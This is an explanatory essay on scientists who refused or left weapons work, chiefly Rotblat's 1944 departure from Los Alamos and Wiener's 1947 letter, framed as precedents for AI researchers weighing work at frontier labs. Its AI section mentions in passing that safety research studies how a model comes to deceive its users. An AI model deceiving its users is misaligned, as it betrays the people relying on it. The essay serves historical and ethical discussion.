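# Scientists who withdrew from weapons research as precedents for AI researchers

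## What does it mean to withdraw from weapons research, and why is AI work compared with it?

"Withdrawal" here means that scientists decline to join a weapons project, leave it, or keep their results from it because they think the work is wrong or too dangerous. The best-known cases date from the 1940s. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944. In a letter published in 1947, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused to give a missile engineer a paper that Wiener had written during the war.

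People who worry about artificial intelligence now cite these cases as precedents for AI researchers, some of whom believe that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe. How well a case fits depends largely on what the scientist refused to do and why. Most of the cases are hard to understand without some knowledge of the bomb project.

### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled Germany that year, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists soon saw that an unchecked chain reaction might make a bomb, and they noticed that the discovery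 had been made in the capital of Nazi Germany.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, helped Albert Einstein draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein called powerful new bombs conceivable but much less certain than a chain reaction, and thought they might be too heavy for an aircraft. The only evidence he gave of German interest was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating some of the American experiments. But according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy, Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for alerting Americans that Germany might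 win a race to the bomb, and that Hitler would be more than willing to use it. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium that October.

Their case was an early instance of the race argument, the claim that one should build a dangerous technology because a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. It persuaded even people who disliked the conclusion, including Einstein, who set aside his lifelong pacifism. Many of the scientists hoped that if the Allies had the bomb too, nobody would use it. In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, the mathematician Lamperti (2012) argues that, in hindsight, the Allies would have done better not to build the weapon. Yet he cannot see how anyone could have justified holding back in 1940 or 1941, and he knows of no well-informed Western physicist who tried.

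Roosevelt approved production of a bomb in January 1942, and in June he told the Army to take charge of building the plants. The Army's Manhattan District, which gave the project its name, dates from 18 June 1942 according to the National Park Service and from 13 August according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took command in September. The project came to employ over 130,000 people. Much of the effort went into producing the explosive material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it from the rest. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium as an alternative. Scientists began designing the bombs in April 1943 at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

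The United States led the project, with British and Canadian participation. Britain had done important early theoretical work but could not pay for a full programme during the war, and Gosling writes that its government reluctantly accepted American leadership. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms at Quebec in August 1943, and a British team went to the American sites. Rotblat followed in January 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* recounts that Groves had made an exception for him because he would not give up his Polish citizenship.

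The timing of events matters to how later writers have interpreted these scientists' choices. Gosling notes that the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942. The US Army took up work on the bomb at about the same time. The Allies did not learn that the German programme had failed until an intelligence mission code-named ALSOS followed their armies into Europe in 1944. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945. Ten weeks later, on 16 July, the Los Alamos scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. At the start of 1947 the Army transferred the whole programme to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

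A physicist who had joined only because of Germany lost that reason some time between the end of 1944 and May 1945, while the bomb was still unfinished. Working on a dangerous project only while a stated reason for it holds is conditional participation. Many people at Los Alamos had started on roughly those terms.

### Four acts under one name

Accounts of scientists who refused often run together four different acts.

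Lise Meitner was invited to work with Frisch and some British scientists at Los Alamos, but she refused, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the line in its profile of her, and Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* traces it to Ruth Sime's 1996 biography. The National Park Service dates the invitation to 1942, and Today in Science History dates it to 1943. The later year fits better, since Groves did not choose the Los Alamos site until November 1942 and the British team went there only after the Quebec agreement.

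Rotblat left midway, after about five years of work on the problem, most of them in Liverpool.

Wiener, who had no post on the missile project to resign from, withheld results instead. In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), he told the engineer that he was keeping back a paper he had written for a wartime government committee, along with any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

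Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Edward Teller had asked him to help build it in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's own history, Bethe opposed weapons of that size and doubted that anyone could make one, but he joined the project after the Korean War broke out in June 1950.

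These acts differed greatly in how much they hindered a project. Meitner refused to join, so the project lost nobody it already had. Rotblat stopped contributing, but only after five years of work. Wiener himself pointed out that his correspondent could still ask the government for the paper. Even Bethe's absence may have mattered little while it lasted. In his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at a security hearing in 1954, he said that extra people could not have sped up the work during 1950 because nobody yet had a design that looked likely to succeed.

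Protesting from inside a project is different from withdrawing from it. In June 1945, a group of scientists still working on the Manhattan Project in Chicago proposed, unsuccessfully, that the government demonstrate the bomb before using it in combat.

### Two kinds of reason

People who withdraw can mean "I must not take part in this" or "my taking part makes the outcome worse." Someone may hold both views at once, and people blur them in ordinary conversation, but different evidence bears on each.

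In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams devised an example about George, a young chemist who badly needs work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife having to support them is harming the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. George is completely replaceable, in the sense that someone else would do the same work if he refused. His refusal would therefore leave his family worse off and might well lead to more chemical weapons.

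A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams doubted that he should. He argued that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. Critics of such refusals call them squeamish because they think the refuser keeps his own conscience clear while others suffer the consequences. Williams, who discussed this charge in connection with a second example, replied that it adds no new consideration. In his view, the critics are only inviting the refuser to see his own feelings from the utilitarian point of view, which is what is in dispute.

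In his letter, Wiener refused to supply the paper, though he acknowledged that the engineer could get it anyway with enough effort and that the refusal was therefore a protest "pro forma". He refused because he did not want any part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples". This is a participation reason, and it holds even if somebody else would supply the paper, as Wiener accepted. He also gave outcome reasons. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and he was glad that the paper was hard to get because this gave him an occasion to raise the issue with other scientists.

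In his testimony, Bethe explained his choices by their likely outcomes and said almost nothing about keeping himself free of complicity. He said he started work in the summer of 1950 mainly in the hope of proving that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which he thought would have given the United States the greatest security it could have. In the spring of 1951, Teller had the idea that made the weapon look feasible. Bethe felt that if the bomb was possible, the United States should have it "first and as soon as possible", and he conceded that he might have taken a different attitude in 1949 had he known. Reasons based on outcomes should change when the facts do, as Bethe's conclusion did after one technical discovery, and this makes them hard to apply to AI research.

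When someone cites one of these scientists to an AI researcher, what they have to show depends on why the scientist withdrew. If the scientist acted on a participation reason, they have to show that building AI is the kind of thing one must not take part in, but not that resigning would slow it down. If the scientist acted on an outcome reason, the argument depends much less on the moral comparison and mostly on the researcher's circumstances. These include whether there is a rival and how close it really is, who would replace the researcher, and what the researcher would do instead. Even if a physicist's circumstances justified resigning in 1944, that doesn't show that an engineer's circumstances justify it in 2026.

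Rotblat's reasons for leaving are hard to classify. *Rotblat Account* says that his presence at Los Alamos lost its whole purpose once Germany had evidently given up on a bomb, which suggests that he had worked there for an outcome reason that no longer applied. Yet the same 1985 essay calls the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon abhorrent. A natural reading is that he had felt this abhorrence all along, but his fear of Germany had outweighed it. If so, a researcher who feels no abhorrence towards the work itself can learn less from him than the usual version of his story suggests.

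Williams also warned that when someone follows the example of a right act and does wrong, the two situations must have differed in some way the imitator missed. Such examples can still influence people. Williams thought George's choice would have hardly any influence because nobody would notice it, but Wiener sent his letter to other scientists so that they would know of it when they faced similar requests.

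### The comparison with AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two kinds of work at these companies matter here. Capabilities work is research and engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. A clear example is pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the risks of AI, had worked on the pretraining team. Safety work is research meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do, for instance by studying how a model comes to deceive its users. The two kinds of work can overlap, because a technique that makes a model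 more reliable may also make it more useful and saleable.

The simplest reason to compare AI work with work on the atomic bomb is that some of the people building AI say it could kill very many people, and they go on building it.

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he had taken a job at Anthropic, helping to design the character of its model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, much of it studying risks from AI. In the announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species at 10% or more. He also thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that everyone who chose to work there should face that.

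He makes a conditional version of the race argument. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) do not justify the present risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else will build it anyway. He thinks the proper remedy would be an enforceable agreement that nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. Without one, he does not think Anthropic should shut down, because some of its competitors seem set to go ahead regardless. He accepts that the company may at some point be right to drop out of the race by itself, and says he would leave if he came to think that joining had been a mistake. His conditions for taking part are looser than Rotblat's, because no single event would end his participation as the collapse of the German programme ended Rotblat's.

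Carlsmith also keeps the two kinds of reason apart. He writes in a footnote that, as a first approximation, a person who joins a harmful institution should expect to add to the harm, though that person's particular work may outweigh this. Even if it does, taking part may still be impermissible, a question he does not try to settle in general. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and he thinks, with less confidence than he would like, that Anthropic does more good than harm.

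One commenter rejected this, writing that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and that Carlsmith must know, deep down, that taking the job was unconscionable. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections and the answers differently. The critic also argued that Carlsmith could do far more good by campaigning for an international treaty, an objection that would apply even if there were nothing wrong with the job.

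## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave Los Alamos in 1944?

Rotblat apparently said nothing in public about his reasons for forty years. In 1985 he published an essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the familiar story rests largely on it. Four years later he discussed the same events with the historian Martin Sherwin, in a conversation available as the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. He told Sherwin that he had long avoided the subject. He wrote the essay because John Holdren, who sat on the journal's board of editors, would do him a favour only if he wrote it.

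Biographers have since studied Rotblat's papers in Cambridge and found his departure more complicated than the essay suggests. They accept that he objected to the bomb but question how far that objection explains why he left when he did.

### A reason to build the bomb

Early in 1939 Rotblat detected the neutrons from fission in his own experiments and immediately thought of a bomb. He wrote in 1985, as quoted in The Independent, that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He was afraid that someone would build such a weapon, but it did not occur to him that he might.

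That April he moved from Warsaw to Liverpool to work for a year with James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and would later lead the British team on the Manhattan Project. A German journal article that mentioned military uses of fission made the danger seem more real, and over the following months Rotblat developed an argument from deterrence. Like many of the scientists who worked on the bomb, Rotblat hoped that an Allied weapon would keep Hitler from using one, without the Allies having to use theirs (Martin Underwood, *Joseph Rotblat*, 2009).

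The argument did not persuade Rotblat straight away. In August 1939 he went back to Poland and put the matter, with some rough calculations, to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Rotblat recalled in the Nuclear Museum interview that Wertenstein could see nothing wrong with the general idea but would not advise him, saying it was a question for his own conscience. Wertenstein did say that he would not do such work himself.

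Rotblat had also come to fetch his wife, Tola, who was recovering from appendicitis. *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, by his biographer Andrew Brown (2025), recounts that her doctors thought her unfit to travel. Rotblat therefore went back across Germany alone, on one of the last trains. The war began two days after he reached Liverpool, and Poland fell within weeks. He could not see what would stop Germany, and he decided that he had to overcome his scruples. He went to Chadwick and proposed working on a bomb. He did not know that the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls would soon be studying the same problem in Birmingham. He told Sherwin that because he had started the work on his own initiative, he felt more responsible for it than people who had been recruited.

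In 1939, Rotblat wanted a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, rather than to win a race. He wanted it to stay unused, and his argument gave no reason to build it if Germany had no bomb.

### Groves at dinner

At Los Alamos Rotblat joined the group that ran the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and measured the gamma rays that accompany fission. He lodged at first with the Chadwicks, and in March 1944, he wrote, General Groves came to dinner there and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had enabled Germany to invade Poland. But thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the western Allies prepared their landing in Europe, and he felt deeply "the sense of betrayal of an ally".

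Rotblat conceded that he might not have remembered Groves's exact words. In his 1989 retelling, Groves called subduing the Russians one purpose of the project, which is less startling than calling it the real one. Nobody at the table responded to the remark. Rotblat was too stunned, and Chadwick rarely said much. Rotblat thought he might have mentioned it afterwards to the physicist Martin Deutsch, a colleague, but he was not sure. The evidence for the remark is therefore his own recollection, which he first published 41 years after the dinner.

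General Groves's appointment book is consistent with the story. Robert Norris, a biographer of Groves, checked the story against it and reported the result in a comment on a 2012 blog post by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, titled *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves visited Los Alamos nine times in 1944, including 1–3 March and 25–29 March. Norris thinks the later March visit is more likely to be the one in the story, because Rotblat had visited Groves's office in Washington on 25 February, before travelling to New Mexico.

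The same entry shows that Rotblat was slightly wrong when he told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January. *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a Times Higher Education review of Brown's book-length biography, gives February, and on Norris's dates he can hardly have settled in before the end of that month. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he left England in January, so he may have been remembering his departure date.

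Norris had also asked Brown, at a meeting Wellerstein attended, whether Groves really said it. Brown thought it not implausible. Wellerstein agreed, since an American general might naturally have seen the Soviet Union as the next enemy, but he felt the anecdote had something "too perfect" about it.

Even if Groves said exactly what Rotblat remembered, the remark did not make Rotblat leave. Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months, and suggested that the news about Germany was a more likely reason. Rotblat later said much the same. In a piece published in The New York Review of Books after Rotblat's death in 2005, a writer described asking him by email why he left. Rotblat replied that the remark had shocked him, but that he decided to leave because he learned that Germany had no large bomb project.

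Rotblat's other worry came from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on a special radio. Sometimes Bohr stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only about Germany and had never considered what the weapon would do to the world after the war. These talks gave him a reason to regret the project whatever the Germans did, but he kept working on it.

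### What he knew about Germany, and when

Rotblat could judge the work's progress better than most because he sat on the laboratory's coordinating council, which was mainly for section heads. There he heard how much trouble his colleagues were having with implosion, the technique of using explosives to squeeze the bomb's core. He reasoned that if the Americans needed this long, with their money and an industry untouched by bombing, the Germans could not be ahead.

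His accounts differ on how early he reached that conclusion. In the 1985 essay, he described reaching it gradually over the year, and in 1989 he spoke of becoming unhappier over several months. But in a 1998 interview, which Underwood reproduces in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had realised "as soon as I came to Los Alamos" that his fear was groundless and that his being there was "not really justified". He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

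If the 1998 version is right, Rotblat spent most of 1944 helping to build a weapon that he already thought unnecessary for its original purpose. He carried on because he could not rule out a German bomb, however unlikely. That set a demanding condition for quitting, which he might never have met without someone telling him that there was no German bomb.

Chadwick, who had by then moved to Washington, mentioned to Rotblat on a return visit to Los Alamos that there was intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat dated this conversation to October 1944. This surprised Sherwin, who knew of no firm knowledge before the ALSOS mission found direct evidence later that year, and he asked twice whether the date was right. Rotblat insisted that it was. He said that intelligence had had something before ALSOS, and that Chadwick often heard such things before other people did. Earlier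 that year, for example, Chadwick had told him about strange German constructions on the Normandy and Belgian coasts and asked him to work out whether the Germans could shell London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that they could not make enough of it.

Other evidence points to a later date. Norris writes that Groves himself was not convinced until the end of November or the beginning of December. According to The New York Review of Books, the news came from evidence that ALSOS gathered in Strasbourg, which Groves presumably passed to Chadwick and Chadwick to Rotblat. If so, Rotblat could hardly have heard before late November. In a 1996 article quoted by another commenter on Wellerstein's post, Rotblat gave the date only as "late 1944" and said he asked to leave a few days after Chadwick told him.

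If the conversation took place in October, Rotblat took perhaps two months to leave, but if it took place in December, the request, the security inquiry and the packing all happened within a few weeks. The month is also relevant to whether Chadwick had his own reasons for wanting him gone.

Whichever date is correct, Rotblat learned the decisive fact through a friend with access to intelligence. Norris says Groves tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working, although some of it probably got through. Anyone at Los Alamos whose participation depended on the German threat therefore relied on an organisation whose head wanted them to stay for news of that threat.

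### The dossier and the lost box

Chadwick was unhappy with Rotblat's request to leave. According to the Nuclear Museum interview, he warned that it would cause a great deal of unpleasantness with the Americans, and he never came to share Rotblat's reasons, but he passed the request on. The intelligence officers had to approve the release, and their chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly east and parachute into the Soviet-held part of Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

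Rotblat called the file a "load of rubbish" with a grain of truth in it. The true part was that he had been meeting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security regulation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History identifies her as Elspeth Bobbs, and Rotblat said he had only been trying to help a young woman in distress. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, and he could show that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, the security officers threatened him with arrest if he told anyone.

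Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to give a personal reason for his departure, that he was worried about his wife, Tola. In his essay he calls this only the ostensible reason. In 1989 he allowed that it had been partly true, which is plausible, since she had last written to him in December 1939. His colleagues gave him a party and he called on Oppenheimer to say goodbye, but he did not explain himself to any of them.

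Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Before sailing, he stayed in Washington with the Chadwicks, and Chadwick helped him load a box onto the train to New York. Rotblat wrote that it held all his research notes and correspondence. When he reached New York a few hours later, the box was gone, and he never got it back. Some people suspect that de Silva took it to keep the papers out of Soviet hands. The suspicion that Rotblat was a spy persisted. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Joseph Rotblat*, the United States did not let him back in until 1964.

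### Did Chadwick push him out?

Brown had used Rotblat's archive for his biography, and in 2011 he gave a talk on what he had found there about Rotblat's departure. Brown's argument reached many readers through Wellerstein, who heard him speak in June 2012 and wrote it up before reading the book. Wellerstein's summary is therefore second-hand and quick, and he later added a footnote correcting its dates.

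One explanation for Rotblat's departure is his nationality. He was still a Pole who meant to go home and continue doing physics there, and Groves had made an exception for him at Chadwick's request. Groves did not want people who knew how to make a bomb scattering across the world after the war. A similar problem then arose with several French scientists, whom Groves had accepted at British insistence but kept in Canada, away from American data. Once the Germans had left France, these men wanted to visit Paris and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves objected, and the British and American governments quarrelled over it. Brown argues that it was then in Chadwick's interest to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from the British team, including Rotblat. On this view, Rotblat was, in Wellerstein's words, "actually pushed out".

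How much the French dispute explains depends on when Chadwick gave Rotblat the German news. Wellerstein, in a footnote, dates the start of that dispute to December 1944. If Chadwick told Rotblat in October, and Rotblat asked to leave within days, the dispute cannot have prompted his request. If they spoke in late November or December, the conversation and the dispute would be very close together, and Chadwick might have had the French in mind when he raised the subject of Germany. The October date rests on Rotblat's memory, which was wrong by a month or so about his arrival, though he was emphatic about October.

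Chadwick's reported reluctance also counts against the idea that Rotblat was pushed out, since Chadwick would probably not have told him not to go if he wanted him gone. But the evidence for this reluctance, too, comes only from Rotblat, and Chadwick could have objected at first and found the departure convenient a few weeks later.

According to Brown, Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" to British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Chadwick wrote that nobody then in England had wider experience of the cyclotron, and that Rotblat knew a great deal about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. He wanted Rotblat to revive the Liverpool department and collate the data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Brown's wording suggests that Chadwick wrote this once Rotblat was in London. If so, it is better evidence of what Chadwick planned to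 do with Rotblat than of why he let him leave.

Most likely, Rotblat asked to leave and his superiors had several reasons not to keep him. He was a Polish citizen on a British team, there was a security file on him, though a flimsy one, and work was waiting in Liverpool. Those reasons could explain why he was released, but not why he wanted to leave. Brown has come to a similar view. In 2025 he called the circumstances "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble".

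### Discrepancies in the archive

Underwood raised different doubts in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013). He found papers in the archive that are inconsistent with parts of Rotblat's account of Los Alamos, and he considered how these contradictions could have arisen. He still described Rotblat as having "walked out", not as having been dismissed.

Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents in the box and that nobody ever recovered it. But the Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue entry for his scientific papers, *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937–1991*, lists a small group that survives from his work at Los Alamos in 1944. He might have carried a few sheets in his luggage, obtained copies later from Chadwick or another member of the British team, or used "all" loosely. The surviving papers are a reason for some caution about details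 in the essay that no one else recorded, but they do not show that the box was never lost, and they have no bearing on his motives.

In the essay, Rotblat wrote that the bomb had convinced him that even pure research soon finds applications. He said he wanted to decide for himself how others applied his work, so he turned to medicine and "completely changed the direction" of his research. A reader could easily assume this happened in 1945, but it took about five years. This second mismatch matters more than the first to anyone who holds him up as an example.

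### Liverpool, 1945 to 1950

In February 1945, within weeks of landing, Rotblat wrote a memorandum on nuclear research. Underwood's conference slides, *Joseph Rotblat’s return to Liverpool University*, list its main proposals, including plans for the cyclotrons at Liverpool and Cambridge and some nuclear work to help post-war reconstruction. That year he became Liverpool's Director of Research in Nuclear Physics. When Chadwick came home, he found the department in much better shape than he had expected and praised Rotblat's ability in a letter to the American physicist Ernest Lawrence.

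The two men agreed to build a synchrocyclotron, a more powerful accelerator. Rotblat chose the site, the crypt of an unfinished Catholic cathedral, where the terrain would give some protection from radiation. His funding application won the largest university grant from the government's research department. Meanwhile, he studied nuclear reactions with the older cyclotron, using photographic plates to record the particles. The synchrocyclotron was in use from 1954 to 1968, long after he had left.

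Although none of this was bomb design, Rotblat was still close to Britain's atomic programme. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *University of Liverpool papers, 1936–2000*, he discussed national atomic research with Chadwick, and from 1945 to 1950 he corresponded with the Ministry of Supply and the Atomic Energy Research Establishment, mostly about equipment and staff. The centre's description of his scientific papers also mentions post-war work on "Tube Alloys", the code name of the British bomb project. He taught undergraduates throughout, and Wellerstein reports Brown's point that Rotblat knew some of his nuclear physics students would go on to work in the British atomic programme.

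Rotblat's private life in these months makes it hard to see his choices as simply following from a principle. In March 1945 a letter from his brother-in-law told him that the Nazis had murdered Tola and her mother at the Belzec extermination camp. Six members of his family had survived. To help them leave Poland, he applied for the British citizenship he had refused in 1943, and Chadwick's letters to him that year are full of the practical difficulties. Rotblat therefore had strong reasons to stay where he was and on good terms with Chadwick.

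Rotblat learned about Hiroshima from the radio at six in the evening on 6 August. In a recording quoted in *Joseph Rotblat's Memories of 6 August 1945* (2013), he said that until then he had kept a faint hope that the calculations would prove wrong. By contrast, Chadwick's wife, Aileen, reported "much jubilation at success" in a letter of 14 August, quoted in Underwood's slides, and supposed that Liverpool was basking in reflected glory.

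After Hiroshima, Brown writes, Rotblat resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move from academic nuclear physics into medicine. He also rejected the deterrence argument that had brought him into the project. Underwood writes in *Joseph Rotblat* that he now thought it false, because Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences. Rotblat had left in 1944 because he concluded that there was no German bomb to deter. But if an Allied bomb would not have deterred Hitler anyway, Rotblat's own case for starting work in 1939 had been unsound from the beginning.

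Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons. His Liverpool colleagues seem to have liked the idea. Left-wing physicists, including Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, opposed it most harshly. They said a halt would leave the United States with a monopoly and let it dictate terms until the Soviet Union also had the bomb. Rotblat had heard a version of this race argument before, but this time it came from people who feared American power.

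Rotblat turned to medicine gradually. With encouragement from doctors at the Liverpool Royal Infirmary, he began using radioactive iodine to examine the thyroid gland, which helped to tell a goitre from a tumour. In 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and after a long delay he moved there in 1950. Chadwick worked hard to keep him in nuclear physics. Rotblat told Brown in 1994 that, in a last attempt, Chadwick said he was close to election to the Royal Society and would never get in if he took the job. The Society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86. This suggests the move hurt his career more than leaving Los Alamos had, since in 1945 he had gone straight into a senior post.

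### Mixed motives

Rotblat had warned his readers that he was leaving out personal matters and that they were not unimportant. They included his wife, Tola, who was in occupied Poland, his wish to go home, and a nationality that made him awkward to employ. The timing still favours his own explanation. He had been worried about Tola since 1939, and he took all his belongings to Los Alamos because he expected to travel straight from America to Poland after the war. His citizenship had been a difficulty since 1943. The new developments in late 1944 were the news about Germany and, if the later dates are right, the French dispute.

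Rotblat's personal motives don't affect the argument that conditional participation should end when its condition no longer holds. They matter much more if he is cited as evidence that scientists will act on conscience even when it requires great personal sacrifice. He had family reasons to be in Europe and a laboratory to go to. He also answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer, which gave him a way out that an American physicist lacked. However, he left under suspicion of espionage and remained under suspicion for twenty years.

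Rotblat's silence limits the precedent more than his motives do. He obeyed the order to conceal his reason for leaving, so his colleagues at Los Alamos thought he was leaving because he missed his wife, and his departure gave them no example to follow. In the essay he asked why others whose main motive had been Germany did not quit as well. One reason may be that most of them had not heard what Chadwick told him, and he was not allowed to tell them.

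At the end of the essay, Rotblat asked whether scientists had learned enough not to repeat their mistakes, and said he was unsure even of himself. He was not an absolute pacifist, and wrote "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way" if a similar situation arose. He presumably meant joining the project, since he hardly regretted leaving it. He thought that moral concepts, including his own, "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". He concluded that the main effort had to go into preventing nuclear war, so that scientists would not have to face that choice again.

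## What did Norbert Wiener refuse in 1947, and did he keep to it?

Unlike Rotblat, who kept his reasons to himself for forty years, Norbert Wiener sent his to a national magazine. Wiener had never been part of the bomb project, but during the war Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University, asked him to help with a diffusion problem in separating uranium isotopes. Wiener later recalled that he didn't think he was particularly qualified for it and was busy with his own work. He showed little enthusiasm, and nobody asked him again. Afterwards he was very glad to have had no part in the bomb, but he had not turned the work down on moral grounds.

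Wiener was busy with other war research, which he did willingly. He refused later, when an engineer asked for a copy of his report on that work.

### The wartime report

Wiener's problem was how to aim an anti-aircraft gun. A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunners have to fire at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. They can't predict that position just by extending the aircraft's path in a straight line, because the pilot swerves and the record of the path contains tracking errors.

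Wiener treated this as a problem in statistics. Let $x(t)$ be the aircraft's true position at time $t$, and $y(t)$ the position that the trackers record, errors included. He estimated the position a time $\alpha$ into the future by adding up all the past observations, each with its own weight:

$$\hat{x}(t+\alpha)=\int_0^\infty h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The function $h(\tau)$ gives the weight of an observation made $\tau$ seconds ago. Wiener looked for the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. With the best weights, the error that remains has no correlation with any past observation, because otherwise one could use that correlation to improve the forecast. This condition yields an equation for $h$:

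$$\int_0^\infty h(\sigma)\,R_{yy}(\tau-\sigma)\,d\sigma = R_{xy}(\tau+\alpha)\quad\text{for all }\tau\ge 0$$

Here $R_{yy}$ measures how closely observations a given interval apart vary together, and $R_{xy}$ does the same for the true position and an earlier observation. Someone who has these two statistics needs no theory of what the pilot intends. The method does assume that the statistics stay the same over time, a property mathematicians call stationarity.

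The equations apply to more than aircraft. With $\alpha$ set to zero, for instance, they can be used to remove noise from any signal of the right kind. The designer of a guided missile needs both noise removal and prediction, since the missile must pick out a position from noisy signals and steer by a forecast of where its target is going. Wiener had also developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, but a missile engineer would have had more use for the theory.

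The National Defense Research Committee, which organised wartime weapons research for the government, received the theory on 1 February 1942 in a report called "The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series". Wiener did not name the paper in his letter to the engineer, but this report is the obvious candidate.

### "A Scientist Rebels"

The *Atlantic Monthly* printed the letter in January 1947. The editor described the recipient only as a research scientist at a great aircraft corporation. The historian Mathieu Triclot identifies the corporation as Boeing in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*.

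The printed letter has no date, but Wiener most likely wrote it in 1946. He mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so he wrote it after 9 August 1945. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* puts the request in 1946, although it attributes the request to the Air Force, which did not become a separate service until 1947. Wiener's own memory is little help with the date. He later placed the episode in a chain of events that began in the autumn of 1944, and he described his shock at Hiroshima as if it had come afterwards. He also remembered telling the engineer that he was unsure whether to share his newer work, whereas in the letter he flatly refuses to share a wartime paper.

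Wiener had not planned to publish the letter, but a colleague with a flair for journalism saw it and suggested the *Atlantic*. Wiener later reflected that he, unlike the colleague, had bound himself to a serious moral commitment.

Wiener's argument begins with the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. He thought the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act", but he did not conclude that science should become secret. During the war, the military had kept scientists on related projects, and sometimes even on the same project, from talking to each other. He wrote that continuing this in peacetime would make the scientist totally irresponsible and eventually kill science.

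This meant he was attacking censorship while practising it, and he admitted that it might sound arbitrary. His answer was "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." That is a good reason for giving scientists a say in what others keep secret, but a weaker justification for deciding alone, as Wiener did.

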